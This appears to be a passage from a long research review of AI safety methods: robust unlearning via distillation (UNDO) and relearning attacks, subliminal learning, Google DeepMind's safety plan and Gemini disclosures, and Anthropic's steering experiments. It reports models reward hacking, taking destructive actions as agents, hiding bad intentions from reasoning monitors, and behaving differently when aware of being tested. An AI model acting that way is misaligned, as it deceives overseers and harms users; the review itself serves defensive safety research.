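These failures might only mean that current unlearning methods are crude. To find out, Lee and colleagues tested an ideal case. For each task, they trained a reference model with both the wanted and unwanted capabilities, and an "oracle" that was never trained on the forget data.

| | Language task | Arithmetic task |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 million | 300 million |
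| Capability to keep | English | Addition and subtraction |
| Capability to remove | Korean | Multiplication and division |
| Reference model's training data | 1 billion tokens of English, 1 billion of Korean | All four operations, plus English text |
| Oracle's training data | 1 billion tokens of English | Addition and subtraction, plus English text |

They then finetuned the reference model to imitate the oracle on both kinds of data. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the teacher's probability $p_T(v)$ for each possible next token $v$ with the student's probability $p_S(v)$:

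$$L = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The loss is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The team also trained a randomly initialised model on the oracle's outputs in the same way. Both students reached a loss close to zero, so they behaved almost identically to the oracle.

Under attack, the student that had started as the reference model quickly relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, while the randomly initialised student relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The difference held at every learning rate, not just the one that worked best for the attacker.

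A model with two weights shows how identical outputs can hide such a difference. Suppose its skill at Korean is the product $g \times w$, where $w$ computes a result and $g$ scales it to give the output, and good Korean requires a product of 3. The reference model has $w = 3$ and $g = 1$. The easiest way to imitate an oracle that knows no Korean is to reduce $g$ to 0. The output is then 0, and so is the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$. A newly initialized student might match the oracle with $g = 0$ and $w = 0.1$.

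An attacker now trains both models to output 3, using squared error and a learning rate of 0.05. The gradient for $g$ is $2 \times (0 - 3) \times w$, which is −18 for the old model and −0.6 for the fresh one. After one step, the old model has $g = 0.9$ and an output of 2.7, so it has recovered almost the full skill. The fresh model has $g = 0.03$ and an output of 0.003.

Lee gives a similar explanation in a later essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. A network's weights support many behaviours at once, and finetuning the network to hide one behaviour leaves most of the underlying structure in place, so an attacker only has to reconnect it. Lee concedes that there is no formal argument that this must always happen.

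### Distilling the unlearned model

A developer who had an oracle would deploy it rather than distill it, so Lee and colleagues tested whether an unlearned model could serve as the teacher instead. They applied GradDiff, MaxEnt or RMU to the reference model, then trained a randomly initialised student on the unlearned model's outputs, a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities on the original training text, including the Korean, rather than to predict the actual next word. These probabilities are informative on English text, but on Korean text a MaxEnt teacher gives nearly every token the same probability, so the student has little to learn from. Nobody has to label the text, because the teacher's probabilities for each passage reflect the unlearning.

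With all three methods, the students resisted relearning much better than their teachers did, and some came close to a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The worst result was for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was poor to begin with. It solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. It also solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and a teacher that shows some of the unwanted skill can pass it on to its student.

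Resistance here means that a model's earlier training on a subject gives it no advantage in relearning that subject. Even the arithmetic oracle reached about 50% on multiplication and division under the strongest attack, and no unlearning method can stop someone from teaching a model a subject from scratch.

### Trading compute for robustness

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training a new model. UNDO (Unlearn, Noise, Distill on Outputs) is a cheaper compromise:

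1. **Unlearn.** Suppress the capability with a standard method. The result is the teacher.
2. **Noise.** Copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights.
3. **Distill.** Train the damaged copy on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the training data once.

The formula for the second step is

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

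where $N$ is a set of random weights like those a new network starts with, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to replace, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ the student is a new random network. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its random counterpart is −0.2. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, settings the team often used, the new weight is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.06 \times (-0.2) = 0.188$. Nearly all the damage comes from shrinking the weight, which fits the team's finding that $\beta$ had much less effect than $\alpha$. Shrinking alone can also work.

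To compare settings, the team scored robustness on a scale where unlearning alone gets 0 and perfect data filtering gets 1. If, after an attack, the model with unlearning alone scores 80% on the forgotten task, the UNDO model scores 65% and the data-filtered model scores 50%, then UNDO's robustness is $(65-80)/(50-80) = 0.5$.

Adding more noise made the model more robust but also made the repair take longer. On the language task the relationship was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. The arithmetic task needed an $\alpha$ of at least 0.55. Getting only halfway to the robustness of filtering took around 30% of the compute of training from scratch.

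At its strongest, UNDO matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the compute. However, the team measured compute in training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. A backward pass is usually estimated to take twice as much compute as a forward pass, so a teacher of the same size adds about a third to each step. This raises the 60–80% to roughly 80–107% and removes most of the saving.

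The saving in labels is more convincing. UNDO needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, while perfect filtering needs them for all of it. But a developer could also train a classifier on a small labelled sample and let it label the rest, as Shilov's team did with Wikipedia. UNDO should therefore be compared with this kind of filtering, which is imperfect but also needs few labels. Lee and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

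### Other methods and dangerous knowledge

On both synthetic tasks, UNDO gave the best combination of retained ability and resistance to attack. The other methods tested included three that were also designed to improve on plain unlearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights where small changes barely affect the outputs, RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of forget data, and UNDIAL uses distillation without damaging the weights first. Several of the other methods performed well before an attack, but SAM and RepNoise got considerably worse as the attacks grew stronger. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also found that SAM's benefits are inconsistent.

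The team then moved closer to the real problem with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. They used Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, but they had only enough compute to distil on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% as many. The model's MMLU scores show that this was too little to repair much damage.

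| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. The team chose $\alpha = 0.25$. UNDO still slowed relearning for both biology and cybersecurity, whether MaxEnt or RMU produced the teacher. But once the loss of general ability is taken into account, it did only about as well as the other robust methods.

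Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation, which is plausible. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the synthetic tasks needed about 20–35% of the original training data. The same share of Gemma 2 2B's training data would be 400–700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. A company could afford that for a model of this size. It is unclear whether it would work, or whether much larger models would need the same share. The small models in the main experiments were also weak. An English loss of 4.94 corresponds to a probability of about 0.7% for the correct token.

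The variety of attacks in the WMDP experiment is worth copying, because a method that resists one kind of finetuning may still fail against another. The attacks varied in their data, format and learning rate, and some began by shrinking the model's weights by 5%. RepNoise was fairly robust to other attacks but much more vulnerable to the ones that began by shrinking the weights.

In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee draws a stronger conclusion than the paper did, arguing that robust unlearning of a finished model with little compute is probably impossible and that the goal itself "may be incoherent". Lee thinks sufficient damage to the network is probably necessary to remove a capability, though it doesn't guarantee removal. The oracle experiment supports Lee's view for methods that train only on outputs, but it is weaker evidence about methods that target a model's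 internals. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* describes one that acts on minor components of the model's representations. Adding it to existing methods substantially reduced how much models recovered under attack, with little or no loss on MMLU. The resulting models still didn't match one that never saw the data, so Lee could be right about complete removal but too pessimistic about improvements that take little compute.

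### Whether robust unlearning could be almost free

The team's main practical proposal is to unlearn the dangerous capability in a large model before distilling it. Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so making the small model robust would take only a little extra finetuning.

This is a good idea where it applies, but the student must start from random or badly damaged weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, note the growing use of on-policy distillation late in training, in which the student generates text and the teacher scores each token. A student at that stage may well have learned the dangerous knowledge during pretraining. It would be in the same position as the finetuned reference model in the oracle experiment.

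The student must also learn only from the teacher's predictions. If the developer also trains it to predict the real next word, it learns directly from the dangerous text, and the developer still has to filter that text out. The same goes for any data the developer adds later.

The biggest limitation is that distillation protects only the student. A company's largest model is usually the teacher, and its dangerous capabilities matter most. Protecting it would mean distilling it into a fresh model of the same size, which would take nearly as much compute as training it again. The proposal is therefore most attractive for small models with public weights, which anyone can finetune.

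It is also unclear how much unlearning adds to filtering with a good classifier. An RMU model may only produce noise on text it detects as dangerous and predict everything else much as before. Distilling such a model would be much like filtering out the dangerous text. The team thinks that small differences in the teacher's predictions on harmless text matter too. For example, a teacher trained on text about two secret laboratories may give some probability to both when processing a harmless sentence about one of them, and a student would then learn about both from text that a filter would pass. This is a reasonable argument for applying unlearning to the teacher, but the team did not test how large the effect is.

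### Knowledge that some users need

Some users legitimately need the removed knowledge, which is why GRAM puts it in removable modules. With distillation, a company could get a similar result by giving vetted users the original model and everyone else the distilled one. It would then have to run two models and protect the original from theft.

Choosing what to remove is harder, because dangerous biology overlaps with ordinary biology. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues point out in *From Dormant to Deleted* that it is also hard to find all the training examples responsible for each kind of knowledge. Lee's team had a related problem with WMDP. The benchmark's forget and retain texts differ in many ways besides danger, so a model could satisfy the unlearning loss by detecting those differences and still answer the test questions. The team had Gemini write questions and answers from both sets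 of texts, so that they shared a format and differed mainly in subject.

### What the student may inherit

Lee hopes that distillation can do more than remove knowledge. If a model behaves well but secretly has bad aims, a fresh student trained on its outputs might actually have the good aims that the teacher only pretends to have. In support, Lee cites subliminal learning, in which a teacher's preferences pass to a student in a hidden way. According to the essay, this transfer requires both models to start from the same weights, so a student with new random weights would be safe from it.

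Tang and colleagues have since found that hidden preferences can pass between models with different starting weights. They gave small Pythia and OLMo models (the teachers) a preference for an animal, then trained other models (the students) on number lists the teachers generated. The table shows the number of runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control student.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
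|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The effect between unrelated models is small but not chance. For Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order, 5,010 runs beat the controls, when chance would rarely produce more than about 590. Blank and colleagues had found nothing when they tried larger models from different families. A Qwen student trained on OLMo's numbers named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. They tested only three animals with one set-up, though, and could easily have missed an effect this weak. (Tang's team also saw subliminal learning with plain gradient descent on all the weights, at a high learning rate, so the earlier failures under those conditions probably came from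 the settings.)

A different starting point therefore weakens the transfer of hidden traits but doesn't rule it out. It is less clear how much this matters for unlearning. A slight preference for elephants is much easier to pass on by accident than the ability to multiply, and Tang's students had already learned what elephants are in pretraining, whereas Lee's had no pretraining. The results are more relevant to the hope about secret aims, which are closer to preferences than to skills.

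Tang and colleagues also found that testing a teacher's behaviour does not reliably show what it will pass on. They trained some teachers on documents with the statement of preference at the start and others on documents with it at the end. Both groups were about equally biased, but the first group passed on much less of the bias.

The method also failed in Lee's own setting when the team made a small model unlearn how to tell stories about trees and then distilled the model. The student relearned the ability quickly, which would not have happened with filtered data. Trees come up in many kinds of stories, so perhaps the teacher's predictions on other text still contained enough information about trees to help the student relearn. The same could happen with dangerous biology, so a company would have to test each new student against attacks before relying on it.

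### Unlearning research by Google's own teams

Researchers at Google DeepMind have also studied unlearning for years, often to protect privacy. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, so a company may need to remove one person's records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch.

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues, who include three Google DeepMind researchers, studied this kind of unlearning in image classifiers. They chose small models so that they could retrain each one without the forgotten images and use the result as the standard for successful unlearning. In one experiment, they tried to make a model forget unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Its accuracy on those pictures fell to around 50%, the same as the retrained model's. They then finetuned it on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten pictures, and its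 accuracy on them returned to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at around 50%.

This is independent evidence that unlearning often only suppresses knowledge, and it is stronger than Lee's in one respect, because the attacker never used the forget set. Siddiqui and colleagues also found that models further from the original in weight space were harder to restore, so they designed methods that push the weights away, and these resisted attacks better. UNDO also moves the weights away from the original, by corrupting them directly. One of the simple baselines in the study halves every weight and then finetunes on the retain set. The halving is UNDO's noise step with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, but the baseline repairs the model with data instead of a teacher's outputs.

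Distance can't be the whole explanation, since random damage also moves the weights a long way. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a measure that also accounts for whether an update changes the weights that matter for the forget set and spares those that matter for everything else. This measure predicted robustness more reliably than distance did across several unlearning methods and model families. The result suggests that UNDO adds noise to more weights than it needs to, and that targeting the weights that matter for the forget set might give the same robustness with a shorter repair.

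Turner co-wrote a more conceptual paper with researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) argues that the field uses "unlearning" for two different problems. Let $A(D)$ be the model that training produces from a dataset $D$, and let $S$ be the forget set. "Untraining" aims to match $A(D \setminus S)$, the model trained on everything except $S$. "Unlearning" aims to match $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$, where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example of the behaviour to be removed, including those not in $S$.

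Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 virology papers, and the forget set contains 50 of them. Perfect untraining gives the model that would have resulted from training on the other 950, which would still have plenty of virology knowledge. Perfect unlearning gives a model trained on none of the 1,000. Lee's oracle is the kind of model that perfect unlearning would produce. Untraining is the goal when erasing someone's personal data, while removing weapons knowledge requires unlearning.

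The distinction affects how researchers should test their methods. In a membership inference attack, a common privacy test, the tester tries to determine whether a particular example was in the training data. A model could pass this test for all 50 papers and still explain how to culture a virus. Triantafillou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which methods designed for untraining failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted data.

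They leave the difference between suppression and deletion out of scope, but the formal definition they build on does bear on it. For untraining, it requires that for any set $R$ of possible models

$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U \in R] + \delta$$

and the same with the two sides exchanged, where $U$ is the model after untraining and small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ make the two hard to tell apart. The comparison is between weights, not outputs. If unlearning has to meet the same standard, the student in the oracle experiment that started as the reference model would presumably fail it, despite answering almost exactly as the oracle does.

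Some of the lab's researchers have also turned to misuse, which is Lee's concern. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should treat limits on what a model can do as a goal separate from alignment, and that these limits should hold even when someone tries to get around them. They consider controls on the training data, the learning process and the system around the model.

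These papers share Lee's diagnosis, but none of this amounts to Google DeepMind adopting UNDO. The clearest link is Turner, who still worked at the lab when the paper on untraining appeared in April 2026, although its current version lists him at FAR AI. The paper doesn't cite *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

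## What Google DeepMind adopted

A lab can use a method for years without announcing it, and its researchers can recommend a method that never gets near a product. Outsiders therefore have to piece together what Google DeepMind adopted. Four kinds of evidence are useful:

1. The lab's researchers include the method in their published plans.
2. Google reports using the method on a model that it has released.
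3. People at the lab other than the method's originator work on it.
4. That work continues after the originator leaves.

The strongest evidence that Google DeepMind adopted a method is a report that it used the method on a released model. Inclusion in a research plan is weaker evidence because it takes researchers almost no effort. Work by other staff shows that more than one person is interested in the method, but that work may still be dropped. The interpretability team, for example, spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders before deciding to put its effort elsewhere.

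### Steering in the April 2025 plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind hopes to prevent severe harm from future AI. It deals mainly with misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, and misalignment, in which the model itself knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Turner was one of the 23 core contributors, so any mention of his methods is weaker evidence of the lab's interest than it would be if he had not contributed.

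Shah and colleagues first discuss steering as a way to guide a model while it runs. They expect prompting, the obvious way to do this, to become more expensive and less effective as the number of instructions grows, and they doubt that a developer could put a detailed refusal policy entirely into a prompt. They think methods that use a model's internals, such as conditional activation steering, can do better.

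This was optimistic, since steering had lost its advantage over prompting in the lab's trial on Gemini. But the trial had tested only vectors that were always on, so it didn't directly contradict the plan. A bigger difficulty is that conditional steering would have to work better than inserting text telling the model to refuse, which is much easier. Elsewhere, the plan suggests inserting such text, ending the conversation, or switching to a weaker model when a classifier flags a request as misuse.

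The plan's survey of interpretability techniques also covers steering vectors. Shah and colleagues rate them as needing few resources but giving low confidence, because a vector may not always work as expected outside the setting that produced it. They then consider six uses for interpretability, including checking a model for hidden misalignment and monitoring it after release. Five of these mainly require understanding the model. The sixth, red teaming, in which developers attack their own model to find its faults, could make equal use of techniques for understanding the model and for controlling it.

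They class steering as a control technique, which leaves it a small role. Most of machine learning already aims to control what models do, they argue, and interpretability has more to add where the aim is understanding. The Gemini trial fits this view, since steering had to compete there with prompts and LoRA. They do suggest one use for steering, which is to make a model's written reasoning match the computation that produced its answer. They think adding vectors while the model runs might be enough.

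### Gradient routing and unlearning in the plan

Shah and colleagues discuss unlearning as a defence against misuse. They write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal but "has so far remained elusive technically", and that removal might harm too many beneficial uses to be practical.

Shah and colleagues consider a capability completely removed if restoring it would take about as much effort as creating it in a model that never had it. Lee's relearning attacks measured almost exactly that comparison. The plan also allows for a lower standard. If a company keeps a model's weights private, outsiders have fewer ways to finetune it, so a method that only makes the capability harder to restore can still reduce the risk. Shah and colleagues therefore prefer the broader term "capability suppression".

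That lower standard weakens the case for robust unlearning in Gemini, whose weights are private. Distilling an unlearned model would make more sense for Google's open Gemma models, and documents on Gemini might not mention it even if Google had used it for Gemma.

The plan covers three ways of suppressing a capability:

- Filtering requires somebody to classify every piece of data, which Shah and colleagues expect to be expensive and somewhat inaccurate.
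- Gradient routing beats filtering in simple settings with some wrong labels, provided there aren't too many. They don't yet know whether it would seriously damage the model's general abilities.
- Unlearning produces some suppression in practice, though researchers disagree about whether any published method truly removes knowledge. Distillation is not among the options that Shah and colleagues describe.

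Shilov's team measured a modest penalty from gradient routing in a small model, but nobody has published the corresponding figure for a model of Gemini's size.

Shah and colleagues mention gradient routing again when they discuss what models learn from text about AI. The internet contains a lot of speculation that advanced AI will be hard to align. Shah and colleagues cite Turner and raise the possibility that a model trained on this material learns to predict misaligned behaviour from systems like itself, then behaves that way. They also cite an experiment in which training a model on documents about reward hacking led it to hack rewards.

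A developer could filter out such text or use gradient routing to isolate its effects. But a model that knows little about misalignment would be less useful to people studying it. Shah and colleagues suggest training a separate variant for alignment research, with stronger safety measures. GRAM, published the following year, might make such a variant cheaper to produce by putting this material in a removable module.

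### Probes and jailbreaks in the plan

Shah and colleagues list probes among the ways to detect misuse, and value them because they take little compute and are easy to retrain or adjust. They also recommend the kind of cascade that Kramár's team later tested on Gemini.

The basic recommendation for resisting jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them. Consistency training doesn't appear in that section, although Irpan and Turner were in the middle of their project on it and Shah was a co-author. The omission is probably due to timing. BCT is close to adversarial training, since the developer also looks for prompts that break the model and trains on them. The main difference is that BCT uses the model's own response to the clean prompt as the target.

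### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's commitments about its most powerful models are in the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google DeepMind first published in May 2024 and has updated three times. The latest version it lists, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), is version 3.1 from 17 April 2026.

The Framework defines critical capability levels, the thresholds at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. One example is the ability to give substantial help with a cyberattack. If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google must judge that the model's safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level before releasing it to the public.

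Google divides the safeguards into security mitigations, which stop people stealing the weights, and deployment mitigations, which counter harmful use of the model. Its examples of deployment mitigations are safety finetuning, and monitoring and response; they do not include steering, gradient routing or unlearning.

That omission means little, because Google says it can't always predict which mitigations will be appropriate and may choose specific ones only when a model reaches a threshold. Its examples also cover some of the methods without naming them, since consistency training is a form of safety finetuning and probes are a form of monitoring.

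### Documents on Gemini 2.5 and 3

Google also publishes a model card for each major release and a longer technical report for each family of models. In both the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), Google describes model cards as giving essential information on limitations, mitigation approaches and safety performance. Because a card is a summary, it could leave out a method that Google used.

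Readers can't tell from safety scores which methods produced them either. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that the models kept robust safety scores while becoming much more helpful and pleasant in tone than Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Consistency training could in principle contribute to this. But the copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash that Irpan's team started with was still easy to jailbreak, so that version can't have had effective training of this kind, and any benefit to users would have come later.

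Google reported separately on the most serious risks of Gemini 3 in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). At the time, the Framework covered four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. It also included an exploratory approach to misalignment. A report that follows this structure is designed to show how dangerous a model could be, so it doesn't need to list every technique used in training.

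### What Google disclosed about Gemini 4

Google gave more detail with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on training, safeguards that operate while the model runs, monitoring after launch, and limiting the damage a misaligned model could do. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarised the methods named in the report.

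| Stage | Methods in Mowshowitz's summary |
|---|---|
| Training | Dataset filtering, monitoring during pretraining, post-training data, supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning |
| While the model runs | Several kinds of classifier, text-matching rules, monitors that read the model's written reasoning, "introspection probes" |
| After launch | Further classifiers, monitoring for deliberate misuse, action against accounts |

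Only the introspection probes on the new list clearly belong with the methods in this area of research. They are probably activation probes, because their name matches the Gemini Introspection workstream, the engineers who put activation probes into production. Kramár and colleagues had reported nine months earlier that probes were in use on public versions of Gemini. The new list suggests that Google kept using them after changing models.

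The summary doesn't mention steering vectors, gradient routing, unlearning or consistency training, but Google may still use them. Mowshowitz complains that the company keeps this part vague to protect trade secrets, and some of the categories are very broad. BCT, for example, would fit under supervised finetuning without further description.

The silence is more informative about steering. If Google added a vector to Gemini's activations on every prompt, it would be odd to leave that out of a list detailed enough to include text-matching rules. (Google does monitor how far Argon can be "steered" towards different viewpoints and values, but there the word seems to refer to the model's behaviour, with no connection to steering vectors.)

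Argon's results are as hard to attribute to a particular method as those of Gemini 2.5. Its hallucination rate is less than a third of an earlier Gemini model's, the kind of improvement Turner and Kurzeja had hoped to get from steering. In a test of prompt injection, 0.7% of attacks succeeded against Argon and none against the next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Consistency training might help with hallucination or prompt injection, but so might better data or a stronger model. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) describes Carbon's safeguards only in broad terms, such as model training and real-time defences against misuse.

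Google is restricting who can use Carbon because it is very good at finding security flaws, which makes it useful to attackers as well as defenders. At first only some cyber defenders will have access, and Google will then gradually admit other trusted partners. GRAM could also keep dangerous knowledge from untrusted users, but Google instead controls access to the whole model. This requires no change to training, but it offers no protection if somebody steals the weights, and Google will eventually have to decide what the general public may use.

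### Turner's departure

Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose, in a deal the press reported on 27 April 2026. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that he had campaigned inside the company for months for firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. By his account, the contract contained no binding limits, so he resigned and left on 9 June.

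It isn't yet clear whether his former colleagues are continuing the research. Shah, a co-author on consistency training, was still at the lab in July, and BCT would suit the team's growing interest in production. But most of the published extensions have come from people elsewhere. Only six months have passed, and the consistency training project took ten, so a successor begun in the summer of 2026 could easily still be under way.

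The clearest continuation of this work is outside Google. Team Shard is taking applicants for the winter of 2027, and MATS describes Turner as working on "training invariants into model behavior". Consistency training is meant to produce one kind of invariant, a property that stays the same while other things change, so Turner may be pursuing a more general version of that idea.

The table applies the four tests to each method. For documents on released models, it uses the safeguards listed for Argon, which are the most detailed.

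| Method | In the 2025 plan | Among Argon's listed safeguards | Work by lab staff other than Turner | Work at the lab since he left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | Yes | No | Yes, in the Gemini trial and in interpretability experiments | Unclear |
| Consistency training | Not in the section on jailbreaks | Not by name | Yes, four co-authors | Unclear |
| Gradient routing | Yes, for two purposes | No | None known, apart from advice and help with funding | None known |
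| Unlearning followed by distillation | Unlearning only | No | On unlearning, without the distillation step | Unclear |
| Probes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Probes are the only method that passes every test, but Turner's group didn't invent them. Consistency training is the most likely of the other methods to be in use without public acknowledgement, because the lab's own staff developed it on a Gemini model and an ordinary finetuning system can run the version they recommended.

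### Why the other methods did not spread

Weak results are the best explanation for why Google DeepMind didn't adopt steering. Turner stayed at the lab for about a year and a half after the Gemini trial, so his resignation can't have been the reason. Weak results also explain why the lab would choose BCT over ACT, since BCT stopped far more jailbreaks on Gemini. They don't explain the lab's lack of interest in gradient routing, which has outperformed filtering in several experiments with missing labels.

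The cost of training is a more plausible obstacle for gradient routing, as it is for distillation into a fresh network. Shah and colleagues think the huge cost of pretraining is probably why researchers have done relatively little alignment work at that stage. However, Google does filter its training data, so it is willing to make some safety decisions before training begins. Unlike filtering, which changes only what goes into the training program, gradient routing changes how the program updates the weights. This creates more settings to tune and more ways for an expensive run to go wrong.

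The difference matters because Shah and colleagues explicitly prefer safety measures that they could introduce quickly at any time. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on "mitigations that can easily be applied to the current ML pipeline". They recognise that slower research also deserves investment, but they don't make it the main part of the plan.

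This preference favours BCT, which only adds examples to finetuning. It less clearly favours probes, since Google's engineers had to build access to activations into the production system before they could use probes there. The lab was evidently willing to change its pipeline for a method that promised to save a lot of computation. "Doesn't fit the pipeline" may therefore sometimes mean that a method's benefits looked too small to justify the engineering. If steering had clearly beaten prompting on Gemini, someone would probably have built the infrastructure for it.

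One of Google's rules creates a more specific obstacle for GRAFT, the version of gradient routing that removes reward hacking. Google states in the Argon report that it avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The rule protects the monitors that read a model's reasoning, because a model punished in training for revealing bad intentions may learn to hide them.

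GRAFT relies on a monitor during training, so a broad reading of the rule would forbid it. A narrower rule against penalising what a monitor finds would allow GRAFT and still prevent the most obvious danger. Even so, a company that depends on reading its models' reasoning has good reason to be careful about anything that connects its monitors to training.

There is little public evidence of what Google DeepMind's leaders thought of these methods. The senior safety researchers don't seem to have opposed them. Shah co-wrote both the plan and the consistency training paper, and Nanda helped pay for experiments on gradient routing. Much less is known about the people who decide what goes into Gemini. They may never have considered gradient routing, or they may have rejected it for unpublished reasons.

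Google DeepMind's dependence on Turner explains its publications better than it explains its products. Without him, the lab would have had much less connection with these ideas. But gradient routing became best established at Anthropic while Turner was still at Google. Its progress seems to have depended more on where the original project's leader, Cloud, went than on where Turner, his mentor, worked. This isn't surprising, because the method has many settings and someone who has already made it work has a considerable advantage.

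### Steering in Anthropic's model assessments

Anthropic uses steering differently, to test models before release rather than to change the models customers receive. When its researchers used steering to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, they saw more misaligned behaviour.

A later assessment used steering to look for the causes of reckless behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, researchers investigated why the model sometimes took destructive actions while working as an agent. They steered it with vectors for emotions and for personality traits, and saw three effects:

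- Vectors for positive emotions, such as feeling peaceful or relaxed, made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions.
- Vectors for negative emotions, such as frustration or paranoia, made it deliberate more and take fewer.
- Vectors for a careful personality, such as a perfectionist or an analytical one, also increased deliberation and reduced destructive actions.

The researchers then looked at activations from runs without steering. Just before destructive actions, the activations for positive emotions were higher than usual, and those for negative emotions and rigour were lower. A strong vector can push a model into a state it would never reach by itself, so finding the same pattern in ordinary runs makes it more likely that the steering had revealed a real cause.

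The emotional labels may be imprecise. A vector made from text about feeling relaxed may also represent an informal style or the sense that a task is easy, and either could lead a model to check its work less. The experiment also doesn't show that the model feels anything. The finding about deliberation is more useful than the labels. A developer who accepted it would probably train the model to stop and think before deleting files, rather than release a model permanently steered toward paranoia.

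Steering suits this work because its usual side effects, such as slightly worse prose or lower general-knowledge scores, would annoy customers but do little harm in an experiment, provided the researchers check that the damage isn't causing the behaviour they measure. Prompting is also a poorer substitute here. A developer can tell a model that it isn't being tested, but a model that already classifies the situation as a likely test may treat the reassurance as further evidence of one.

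Google has the same problem with Gemini. Mowshowitz reports that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, and that evidence conflicts on how much this affects its results. Suppressing this awareness with a steering vector, and using random vectors as a control, could help settle the question. Google could do this on its internal copy of the model, without changing the system that serves users.
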